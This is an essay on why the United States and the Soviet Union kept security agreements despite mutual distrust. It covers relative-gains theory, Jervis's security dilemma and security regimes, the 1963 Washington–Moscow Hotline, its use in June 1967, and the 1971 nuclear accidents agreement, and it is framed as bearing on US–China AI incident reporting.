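# Cold War Security Agreements Between Rivals and What They Imply for AI Agreements

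## Relative gains, the security dilemma and Jervis's idea of a security regime

The Cold War was a rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that began in the late 1940s and ended when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Each government built thousands of nuclear weapons and kept plans for a war against the other. They also agreed to set up a crisis hotline (1963), to follow rules for encounters between their warships and limit long-range nuclear arms (both 1972), and to abolish a whole class of missiles (1987). They mostly kept these agreements, even though each side feared that the other would cheat and would gain more from any deal. Why rivals cooperate despite such fears is a practical question again, because the United States and China, who also distrust each other, agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for reporting serious incidents with artificial intelligence.

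### Who gains more

Absolute gains are what a state gets from an agreement, regardless of what the other side gets. Relative gains are what it gets compared with its rival. Scholars disagree about which kind of gain matters to governments. According to Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger's *Theories of international regimes*, neoliberals treat states as rational egoists that look only at their own gains, so good institutions can help them reach bargains that leave everybody better off. Realists start from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no government stands above states and enforces their promises, so a state has to think about how its partner will use its share of the gains. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the 1970s, held that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?", because a partner that gets two-thirds of the joint gain may use it to harm the other state.

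Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this worry into a formula for what a deal is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a state values a deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is a number above zero that measures how much the state minds the gap. If the state would gain 5 and its rival 8, the deal is worth 5 − 3k. If no deal is worth 0, the state should sign only when k is below 5/3. At k = 1 the deal is worth 2. At k = 2 it is worth −1, so the state refuses it despite the gain of 5. If both sides would gain 5, there is no gap, and the deal is worth taking at any k.

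More generally, the side with the smaller gain signs only if k is below V/(W − V). For Waltz's two-to-one split, the limit is 1. The formula also shows why negotiators care so much about equality. If one unit of gain moves from the rival to the state, making the split 6 and 7, the deal's value at k = 2 rises from −1 to 4. Grieco collected real cases of such side-payments. Sweden, for instance, offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank, largely to support Norwegian industry, and this helped draw Norway towards a Nordic economic union.

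Grieco likened k to a term in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, which measures how strongly a state believes it must match every increase in another's weapons. He thought k stayed above zero even between allies. It should be near its highest between two states that plan for war with each other. In Grieco's theory, states are "defensive positionalists", which fear falling behind but don't necessarily want to get ahead. His formula doesn't fully match this description, because it also raises a state's satisfaction when the gap is in its favour.

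Grieco's formula is also less strict than his prose. He wrote that a state will decline a deal if it expects its partners to gain relatively more, even when its own gain is large. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gives the example of a state that expects 25 units while its partner gets 60. Under the verbal rule, the state should refuse. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state should sign. Lieshout considered this a defect. One could equally see the formula as the better statement of the idea, since a state that refused every unequal bargain would sign very few agreements.

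Lieshout's more fundamental objection is that Grieco compares a deal with zero, whereas a state compares it with what would happen without the deal. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. In the example above, suppose that without an agreement the two rivals drift into an arms race that leaves each with a payoff of −4. The state with the smaller gain now compares 5 − 3k with −4, so it signs at any k below 3, where before the limit was 5/3. The worse the alternative, the more inequality a suspicious state will accept, which matters a good deal for two countries whose alternative included nuclear war.

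Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, granted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argued that the effect weakens when there are more than two. In a hypothetical world of two states, if A gains 5 from a deal and B gains 8, A falls 3 behind its only competitor. If there are four more competitors who stay outside the deal, A still falls 3 behind B but moves 5 ahead of each of the others. A would then lose ground by refusing, especially if B could find another partner. This is a good reply to Grieco about trade among a dozen industrial countries, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation in the Cold War, when two states owned nearly all the strategic weapons.

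Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, offers a reply that applies more directly to nuclear rivals. Earlier writers had attributed the worry about relative gains to states' preferences, but Powell traced it to the constraints states face. The constraint that matters is whether force is a usable option. If war is worth fighting, a partner that gains more from a deal can use its advantage to attack later, so even a state that cares only about its own long-run welfare has to consider how much more its partner gains. The deal goes through when war would be too destructive for anyone to start, because the partner can't use that advantage to do harm.

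On this view k is a result, and researchers should study what raises or lowers it. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for political science students, takes this lesson from Powell and argues that the two schools disagreed about which motives to assume, which no evidence of what states do could settle. It adds a more radical claim, drawn from R. Harrison Wagner, that all gains are relative because when two states divide a good such as territory, a better share for one is a worse share for the other. This is right about a border but much less convincing about a hotline or a lower chance that two destroyers collide, since neither side's benefit there reduces the other's. The essay classes such benefits as "dividends", and they may be most of what the parties to a security agreement want.

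Grieco held to his position in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), a joint exchange. He objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to gaps in gains. He has a point about Powell, because whether force is usable is partly a matter of belief. A government that thinks its enemy could exploit a lead in missiles will mind a gap that a calmer government would ignore.

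Still, Grieco himself identified the evidence that would count most against realism. He wrote in a note that neoliberals looking for a crucial experiment should study relations between rich and poor countries or, better still, military dealings between East and West, rather than economic relations among rich countries. Any agreements that worked between Washington and Moscow did so where realists would least expect it.

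### The security dilemma

So far, each state has worried about what its rival might do with its gains from a fair agreement. The security dilemma can arise even between states that want nothing from each other, because steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), is the classic account. A householder can put bars on the windows without frightening the neighbours, but Britain could not build a navy strong enough to protect its shipping without also being able to blockade other countries. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary complained that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the British forgot that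 they could seize Germany's colonies and trade.

Jervis also found an example of the dilemma in a British army memorandum of 1903. Britain and Russia were both thinking of building railways to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would follow if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. The worst case was a Russian railway with no British one. If both built, Britain would be no better off than before and would have spent a good deal of money. Its writer concluded that Britain should build, without considering the possibility that neither country would.

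The standard model for this kind of trap is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. In arms control, defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while the other side keeps it. With the payoffs that the 2024 essay uses, where the state's payoff comes first and its rival's second, the game looks like this:

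| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | −1, −1 | −10, 0 |
| State defects | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

The state does better by defecting whatever the rival does. Defecting yields 0 rather than −1 if the rival cooperates, and −5 rather than −10 if the rival defects. The rival reasons in the same way, so both defect and get −5, when each would have got −1 if both had cooperated. Snidal found that relative gains matter much less when the absolute payoffs do not form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

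Jervis compares this with Rousseau's Stag Hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they share a stag, the outcome each likes best. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. None of the hunters wants to exploit the others, but cooperation can still fail because each may doubt that the rest will stay. States have a further reason for doubt, because a government that means well today cannot bind its successors.

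Jervis goes through the four boxes of the table to explain what makes cooperation more likely. The dilemma depends most on how badly a state is hurt when it is exploited, which the table scores as −10. A state that can survive a betrayal need not arm at the first ambiguous sign of a threat. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued this way, believing that their country was secure enough to let the Soviet Union get a lead. Their opponents thought that a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. A state can also reduce the harm its rival would suffer from being exploited. Around 1960 some American analysts held that the Soviet Union should protect its missiles in hardened launchers, even though this would make them harder for the United States to destroy, because both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union were less afraid of attack.

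Rivals are also more likely to cooperate when they gain less from cheating or more from cooperating. A lead in weapons, for example, is worth little to a state that cannot use it to win territory or influence. Powell later derived a similar result from his model.

Making mutual defection more harmful does not always make an agreement safer. If it is the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes Chicken, in which each driver would rather swerve than crash and so tries to convince the other that he will not swerve. Each side can then use the other's fear of disaster to bargain. Jervis's ideal is a state that would suffer little if its partner cheated on an arms agreement but would suffer greatly in the long run if the agreement collapsed.

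Cooperation also depends on what each side expects the other to do. If each would cooperate provided that the other did, inspection can ease the dilemma by calming immediate fears and giving warning of trouble. The usual term is verification, which covers all the ways one party checks that the other is keeping an agreement, from satellites to inspectors at the factory gate. Jervis admits that even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he also recommends dividing one large transaction into many small ones, so that each party can see how the other behaved last time and risks little in any one round.

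Governments also have to notice that they frighten others. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. Someone who reasons this way will take a Soviet protest as proof of Soviet guilt. Jervis thought that by the late 1970s most American decision makers accepted that Moscow might sincerely fear an American attack, and he counted this among the causes of détente, the easing of tension in that decade. But governments that understand the security dilemma can still misjudge an aggressor. British leaders in the 1930s understood it very well, took Hitler for an insecure man with limited grievances, and helped to bring on a catastrophe.

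Jervis then asks whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether anyone can tell an attacker's weapons from a defender's. The first question covers both spending on new forces and the use of existing ones. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, each round of an arms race is smaller than the last and the race dies down. If striking first with existing forces gives an advantage, a crisis can produce a war that neither side wanted, because each expects the other to attack.

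His evidence comes from the two world wars, when leaders acted on their beliefs about whether attack or defence had the advantage, whether or not those beliefs were true. Before 1914 European leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win. They sought allies early, reacted sharply to one another's arms budgets and, once war seemed likely, hurried to strike first. Machine guns and trenches proved them wrong within months. After 1918 nearly everyone expected defence to dominate, and in 1939 the armies on the Western Front rushed to their fortifications and waited.

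When states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, they can arm themselves without alarming others, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions. This nearly eliminates the security dilemma. The naval agreements of 1922 were meant to create this condition by treaty. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat said his country wanted "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and all weapons look alike, because a peaceful state must then buy the same arms as an aggressor and has good reason to use them early. When defence has the advantage, indistinguishable weapons are tolerable because both sides can be safe with roughly equal forces.

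Jervis concludes that nuclear weapons have the same effect as dominant defence, even though nobody can defend a city against them. A state that can still retaliate after absorbing a first strike has what strategists call a second-strike capability. This makes attacking it pointless, and both sides can have the capability at once. In 1978 the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and it could leave many Soviet increases unanswered without losing the power to retaliate. But security now depends on each side's belief in the other's resolve, and a government may buy weapons it does not need because it fears that restraint will look like weakness. Together with Powell's argument, Jervis's reasoning makes a fair case that k should have been lower for two nuclear powers than their hostility would suggest, though their leaders may not have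 seen it that way.

### Betrayal and detection

Trading partners live under the same anarchy as military rivals, yet they cooperate a great deal. Charles Lipson (1984) observed in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* that anarchy alone therefore cannot explain why security agreements are so much rarer. He attributed the difference to the consequences of cheating. In trade, a country whose partner breaks a promise on tariffs loses some exports and retaliates. In security, the loss may be sudden and grave, and the victim may not see it coming. Jervis described a situation favourable to cooperation, in which a state can bear being cheated but dreads a collapse of the agreement. Lipson judged this situation to be more common in economic affairs.

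Players who meet repeatedly can hold each other to a bargain by threatening to stop cooperating. Suppose each side cooperates until it catches the other cheating, then defects for good. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. With the payoffs in the table above, a state that keeps the bargain gets −1 in every round, while a state that cheats gets 0 once and −5 in every round after that. Cheating is the better choice only if w is below 1/5, so even rather short-sighted governments would keep the bargain.

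Now suppose the cheating stays hidden for m rounds. The cheat gets 0 in each of those rounds before the punishment starts, and honesty is the better policy only if w^m is at least 1/5. With five rounds of concealment, w must be about 0.72 or more. With ten, it must be about 0.85 or more. Throughout the concealment, the honest side loses 10 a round without knowing why. Good verification shortens m, so it can sustain a bargain between states that neither trust each other nor think very far ahead.

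Verification does not help in this way if the first betrayal is decisive. The 2024 essay observes that a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because there is no second round to punish the betrayal in. Lipson noticed a similar effect in the early 1980s. As both superpowers grew more afraid of a pre-emptive strike, strategic cooperation became harder just when they needed it most. He also called monitoring a recurring obstacle in security affairs. Opponents of SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty, stressed how hard it was to check Soviet compliance without inspectors on the ground.

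Lipson quotes Schelling on how much checking is enough. In Schelling's view, a state facing a possible enemy should want to be as confident as the facts justify, rather than simply to feel confident, so it needs a system that would also reveal bad news.

### Jervis's security regime

Every argument so far treats an agreement as a bargain that each side keeps while doing so serves its interests. Some scholars thought cooperation could grow into something more, which they called a regime. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, on which states' expectations converge in some field, and most of these scholars adopted that definition. Hasenclever et al. describe principles as beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, norms as general rights and duties, and rules as prescribing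 or forbidding particular acts.

Jervis took up the idea in an article of the same year, "Security Regimes". He defined a security regime as principles, rules and norms that permit states to restrain themselves because they believe others will do the same. His argument depends mainly on a further requirement, that the cooperation go beyond the pursuit of short-run self-interest. A state has to forgo something it could profitably do now because it expects others to hold back too. Two armies that refrain from attacking because each would lose do not meet this requirement.

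Under Jervis's definition, a balance of power is a security regime only if states restrain themselves. In Waltz's version, states take what they can until other states block them, so it is not a regime. In Morton Kaplan's version, states accept rules of moderation, such as sparing a defeated great power, so it would count as one.

Jervis gave three reasons why regimes are harder to build in security than in economics. First, many security concerns are competitive by nature because, as the security dilemma describes, what protects one state often threatens another. Second, a state that restrains itself by mistake may have no chance to correct the error. Third, governments find it difficult to determine how much security they have or need. The effects of a trade agreement show up in statistics, but a defence minister may learn whether the army was large enough only when a war begins, and will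 be inclined to ask for more in the meantime.

Jervis acknowledged that these are differences of degree. He suggested in a note that the crucial variable is the amount of conflict over an issue, not whether it falls under security or economics. Some security issues divide states less than some economic ones do. He thought such cases might be worth studying but did not pursue them, because security scholars are drawn to issues where conflict is high. His concession is important because two navies may be enemies in every other respect and still have nearly the same interest in avoiding a collision.

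Jervis set four conditions for a security regime to form:

- The great powers must want one. They have to prefer a regulated world to a free-for-all, which means that they must be reasonably satisfied with things as they are, or with such changes as they can get without a major war.
- Each must believe that the others value mutual security too. A state that thinks it faces a Hitler will not look for a regime, even if it is mistaken about its opponent.
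- No major power may believe that expansion is the best route to safety. Jervis had quoted in 1978 the minister who told Catherine the Great that whatever stops growing begins to rot. Governments with that outlook threaten their neighbours even when all they want is to keep what they have.
- War, and the lone pursuit of security, must look costly. Few people today would deny it. Some in earlier generations thought war healthy.

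A state can mistakenly believe that its rivals value mutual security, or that they do not. The list mostly describes favourable circumstances and offers no advice on how a government that distrusts its opponent could begin. The earlier article's remarks on inspection and small steps are more useful for that.

The political scientist Lindley quotes Jervis as calling the Concert of Europe the "best example of a security regime". The Concert was the practice by which Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, soon joined by France, managed European affairs together after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. Jervis thought it was strongest until 1823 and survived in weaker form until the Crimean War of the 1850s. In its best years, the powers passed up chances to exploit one another's weakness and made more concessions than they had to. They still followed their interests, but took a broader and longer-term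 view of them than states usually do.

The conditions fit the Concert well, perhaps because Jervis derived them from it. Twenty years of war had shown everyone how destructive the alternative was. Liberal statesmen feared that large armies would bring despotism and conservatives feared that war would bring revolution, so both had domestic reasons to keep the peace. But the members disagreed about how tight the system should be. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had revealed himself, and favoured a loose arrangement. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and wanted a tight system that would regulate most disputes and include a right to interfere in other states' internal affairs. Jervis also noted the historian Paul Schroeder's view that most statesmen of the period gave up some narrow advantage for the sake of the Concert, while the Austrian minister Metternich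 generally used it to pursue his own.

One example is not much to build a theory on, and scholars still disagree about basic questions such as whether the Concert promoted peace at all. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, also finds a problem with Jervis's claim, made in a later article, that concerts arise after, and only after, a great war against a state that sought to dominate the rest. This claim makes the circumstances of 1815 part of the definition of a concert. If it were true, nobody could set up a concert to prevent such a war, which is the main reason people want one.

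Jervis argued in 1982 that the United States and the Soviet Union did not have a security regime. By then they had signed the first agreements on strategic arms, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had soured relations. The superpowers had rules and even some norms between them, but he thought these had little autonomy and were best understood as fairly direct reflections of each side's power and interests. The wish to avoid nuclear war did not change his mind. As in the game of Chicken, if one side alone can prevent a war by backing down, the common interest in peace also gives the other side an opportunity to push. In support, Jervis cited Glenn Snyder's stability–instability paradox, which holds that the safer two states feel from all-out nuclear war, the more freely they may fight or bully at lower levels.

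The verdict depends on what "autonomy" means, which is unclear. A government that keeps an inconvenient rule because it wants the rule to last is also serving its long-term interests. In the terms of the repeated game, it has a high w, the weight a player gives to future payoffs. Jervis's account of the Concert rests on long-sighted self-interest, so the difference between a regime and ordinary prudence seems to be how far ahead the parties look and how much present advantage they will give up. Outsiders can rarely observe either directly.

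Hasenclever and his co-authors draw a distinction that is easier to observe, between a regime's effectiveness, which includes whether members obey its rules, and its resilience, which is its staying power when circumstances change. An arrangement that changes with every shift of power among its members has no resilience, even if they obey it perfectly at any given moment. Soviet and American compliance in a year when circumstances were stable would therefore be consistent with what Jervis had already allowed for. He would have more to explain if one of them had kept an agreement after the balance of power had moved in its favour and it stood to gain by breaking the agreement.

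## The Hotline of 1963 and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the two governments were close to war. Their leaders, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, had no quick way of writing to each other. At 4:43 p.m. Moscow time on 26 October (9:43 a.m. in Washington), a messenger brought the American embassy in Moscow a long letter in which Khrushchev looked for a way out of the crisis. Embassy staff translated the letter and cabled it to Washington in sections. The first arrived at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m., according to *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, a State Department volume of diplomatic documents. The White House had the text at 9:15 p.m., according to the telegram's heading in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), eleven and a half hours after the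 letter reached the embassy. The historian Serhii Plokhy says in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday* that a diplomatic letter could take up to 24 hours.

The next day Khrushchev also asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. He feared an invasion of Cuba, so the Soviet leadership broadcast the message by radio without waiting for translators and telegraph clerks, as JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts. On 28 October Kennedy replied to a Soviet broadcast before the official text had reached him, as he explained in his answer, the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

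Radio was fast, but anyone could listen, and a leader who makes a demand in public will find it harder to drop. It was also useless for the part of the bargain that Kennedy wanted to keep secret. His brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the president could say nothing in public about the missiles in Turkey. Awesome Stories' *The Secret Deal* repeats the anecdote that Dobrynin then had to give his cable about the conversation to a Western Union boy on a bicycle.

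The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban missile crisis. Schelling suggested one in 1958, and a magazine editor asked both leaders for one in an open letter in 1960. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on the Electrospaces blog, American officers and diplomats reportedly objected because they did not want the president talking to the Russians without their knowledge. In 1962 both governments included better communication between leaders in their draft treaties on general disarmament, but the Soviet Union would accept it only as part of its full disarmament programme. In December, after the crisis, American negotiators proposed a list of measures that the two sides could adopt together or separately. Six months later the two sides agreed on one of them, the direct line.

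### How the line worked

In Geneva on 20 June 1963, American and Soviet representatives signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* that created the Hotline. Its main text is a few sentences long. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Each promised to keep its own end running and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. They did not define an emergency, and neither promised to reply. The American negotiators had argued the previous December that nobody needed to list in advance the situations in which a leader might use the line.

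The Hotline began as a pair of teleprinters, machines that send and print typed text. It has never been a telephone, although even the State Department's short official history, *Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes it as one. Its designers preferred written messages because they feared that a telephone call would force a leader to respond without time to think. Voice encryption in the early 1960s was also too weak for such conversations. Each government wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, so that no nuance depended on the sender's interpreter.

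Messages travelled by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried technical messages and served as a backup. The backup was sensible, since a Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer ploughed through it.

The messages had to be secret, but neither government would show the other how it protected its own secrets. The two governments solved this with one-time tape. A teleprinter represents each character as a string of ones and zeros. The cipher machine compared each digit of the message with the next digit on a tape of random ones and zeros, and sent a 1 if the two differed and a 0 if they matched. For example, a message of 01101 with a tape of 11010 goes out as 10111. The receiver, who has an identical tape, repeats the comparison on 10111 and gets back 01101. If the tape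 is truly random and the operators destroy it after one use, an eavesdropper cannot break the cipher.

Only the tapes had to be kept secret, so the two governments could use an ordinary machine, a Norwegian model that anyone could buy for about $1,000. Each side made the tapes for the messages it would send and supplied copies to the other through the embassies. Neither learned anything about the other's codes. Using a commercial product removed a small transparency–security trade-off, in which the openness a partner needs may also expose secrets.

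The line opened on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the signing. Washington sent the sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet, and Moscow sent a description of the sunset. Operators have tested the line ever since, Washington transmitting on even hours and Moscow on odd hours. They send poems, stories and passages on nature or music, and avoid politics. The tests keep the translators in practice, and each side would notice within about two hours if the other end had gone silent.

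The two governments have replaced the equipment several times. In 1971 they agreed to move the link to satellites, with one circuit through the Western Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Molniya satellites, which made it much harder to cut by accident. Under the *Annex* to that agreement, the operators had to keep the old circuits running until both sides agreed to retire them. The satellite link entered service in January 1978. In 1984 the governments agreed to add fax machines so that leaders could send maps and photographs. The teleprinters went out of use in 1988. They had sent 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter of some 3,000 words would have taken about 45 minutes. Since 2008 the messages have gone by e-mail over a dedicated network.

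### The messages of June 1967

Operators sent Moscow some information about Kennedy's assassination over the hotline in November 1963, according to *In Case of Emergency the Washington-Moscow Hotline Turns 50*. But the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 1967 war counts a message of 5 June 1967 as the first substantive one. Israel and its Arab neighbours had gone to war that morning. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote that the fighting must stop and asked Washington to use its influence with Israel. The LBJ Library's note to *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ* (1967) shows that President Lyndon Johnson replied about an hour later. The two men had exchanged twenty messages by 10 June.

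Some of the first difficulties were comic. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon and had to order a connection to the White House. American operators asked their Moscow colleagues how to address the premier, so Johnson's first message went to "Comrade Kosygin". The Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Davis, *Memorandum of Conversation*, records this story as later told by Llewellyn Thompson, an American ambassador who advised Johnson during the exchange.

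On 6 June Johnson asked Kosygin to support a United Nations resolution that combined a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours. Meanwhile, his representative in New York agreed to a ceasefire without the withdrawal that Moscow wanted. The Americans were delighted, and Johnson confirmed the new text that evening in his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. Thompson thought that Washington would probably have accepted a withdrawal clause if Kosygin had replied in time. The hotline was of little help when the Soviet government could not coordinate with its own diplomat, and the memorandum did not oblige Kosygin to reply. Any such arrangement, including the crisis lines between the United States and China, has the problem that one side may not answer.

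Two days later Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and the Sixth Fleet launched aircraft towards it. A Soviet officer who saw them on radar might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Johnson wrote to Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin answered within an hour that he had passed the message to President Nasser of Egypt. Thompson considered this a very successful use of the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians.

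The documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* suggest the success was more modest. An American official had already telephoned the Soviet embassy at 10:15 with the same explanation. The fleet commander ordered the aircraft back at 10:40, Washington time, but Johnson's message did not leave until 11:17. It was also incomplete, because the fleet had sent armed aircraft and authorised the pilots to use force, including destruction, to protect the ship. Johnson may not have known the details of these orders, and his main point, that the United States was not entering the war, was true. But Kosygin could not have detected the omission from the text, since the Hotline let him confirm who sent a message but not whether it was accurate.

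The most dangerous exchange came on the morning of 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria. Kosygin warned that if Israel did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would act independently, which might bring the superpowers into "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". He mentioned military measures, and Thompson checked the Russian to confirm that it included the word "military". According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, remembered that people in the room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting.

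Johnson's advisers faced the problem Jervis described with the game of Chicken. Kosygin might be about to intervene or might be testing them, and too polite an answer could look like retreat. They also did not know how far the Israelis had advanced, and Helms tried to reach friendly embassies in Damascus to find out. Johnson sent a calm, reassuring reply while ordering the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines were following the fleet and would report the turn to Moscow immediately. Johnson probably expected this threat to be more convincing than his message.

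The line was quick. The times in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show six messages in just over three hours, whereas one letter in 1962 took more than eleven hours. But the exchange was not orderly. Kosygin's second message left Moscow only five minutes after Johnson's first reply left Washington. He could hardly have had time to read a translation and write an answer, so the two messages probably crossed.

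It is hard to say whether the messages changed the outcome. Kosygin's warning led a senior American official to leave the meeting and press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire, which is presumably what Kosygin wanted. But Washington had been urging a ceasefire for days, and the tension ended when televised news from the Security Council showed that Israel had accepted one. Afterwards some American officials wondered whether they should have let the Israelis go on to Damascus. A 1968 article in *Reader's Digest*, reported by JTA that year, called the episode "a war of nerves and of wills". The exchange let a frightened government threaten without first moving troops, and let its opponent answer before the threat was carried out. Both abilities are useful, but a bolder government could exploit the first.

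The evidence on the Hotline's role in the next Middle East war, in October 1973, is much weaker. The official history printed with the 1963 memorandum mentions only that the line was used again. *In Case of Emergency* credits Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev with using it to ease tension in that war and in two other crises of the 1970s. This general statement does not show that the Hotline restrained anyone in 1973. American forces went on nuclear alert during the war, which tested a political pledge the two leaders had made that summer. The Electrospaces history also lists messages about Afghanistan in 1979, Poland in 1981 and Lebanon in 1982. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and stayed for years, so the messages about Afghanistan did not bring the superpowers closer on that dispute.

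### The Accidents Measures Agreement

The Hotline let leaders decide what to report, but in 1971 the two governments named events that each must report. Negotiators at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, had found that both sides worried about a war started by a technical fault or a disobedient officer. They set up two working groups, one on nuclear accidents and one on improving the Hotline, and both finished before the main talks. The governments signed the resulting agreements on 30 September 1971. The accidents agreement took effect that day and has no end date. Its text appears in the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971).

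Four of its nine articles deal with particular events:

| Article | Event | What a party must do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other side. The weapon's owner must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it without damage | Immediately |
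| 3 | Warning systems detect unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with them or their communications, and this could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other side | Immediately |
| 4 | A planned missile launch that will go beyond national territory towards the other side | Notify the other side | In advance, with no minimum period |
| 5 | Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Act so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation. It may also give or request information | No deadline |

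Article 6 makes the Hotline the main channel for urgent messages. The parties may send less urgent messages another way, such as through their embassies. Under Article 7, they consult on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments. The last two articles cover duration and entry into force.

Article 1 of the 1971 agreement commits each party to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to improve them "as it deems necessary". That phrase lets each party decide which measures to take. Neither side had to fit a particular lock, require two officers to act together, or let the other inspect its arrangements. An outsider could not have shown that either government was in breach. The agreement presumably relied on each government's own interest in preventing its officers from starting a war without permission.

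Articles 2 and 3 leave similar discretion. They apply only if an event "could create a risk" of war, and the government that knows about the event makes that judgement. It has reasons to keep quiet, since reporting an accident is embarrassing and reporting interference with its radars reveals to the rival that they can be disturbed. No inspections exist to catch a government that says nothing. But a government that has launched a missile by mistake badly wants its rival to know that it was a mistake. The duty to notify is strongest where both sides would want to comply anyway, and it probably adds least where a government can safely stay silent.

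The harder problem is that the other side might not believe the notice. A government that had launched a real attack might also call it an accident to delay retaliation. The second half of Article 2 helps here, because if the sender destroys the weapon or warns where it will fall, the other side may be able to check part of the story with its own sensors.

The Hotline may also have been too slow to get a leader an answer about an apparent missile attack before the first warheads landed. On 10 June 1967 Kosygin's three messages each took between 12 and 21 minutes to get from the Moscow transmitter to Johnson, including a first translation. A ballistic missile flies between the two countries in about half an hour. On 9 November 1979 the American warning centre falsely showed what looked like a full Soviet attack, and in November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer made the Soviet government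 fear a real one. The two governments had built the Hotline for cases of this kind, but Electrospaces reports that nobody seems to have used it in either. It is debatable whether Article 3 required a message in 1979, since a warning display with no object behind it may not count as detecting one.

The parties later built on the agreement. In 1985 they signed a common understanding about it at the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that reviewed how the arms treaties were working, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, whatever its direction, which filled the gap in Article 4. The preamble to the 1988 agreement, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), reaffirms the duties of 1971.

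### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The Hotline was badly suited to ordinary business. Under a 1985 presidential directive, American staff needed the president's explicit approval to release a message, and only the president could decide whether to reveal that anyone had used the line. When Jimmy Carter used it to send Brezhnev a rather personal message, the Russians considered this improper. Any message on such a line suggests an emergency, so a leader may hesitate to send one about something probably harmless.

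In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open another channel below the level of heads of government. The preamble to the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) states the aim of reducing the risk that nuclear war could start through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". Each side set up a centre in its own capital, staffed day and night. The centres handle the launch notices already required by Article 4 of the 1971 agreement, and a much larger volume of notices about missiles, bases and inspections under arms treaties. After the Soviet Union broke up, the American centre opened similar links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to support two of those treaties.

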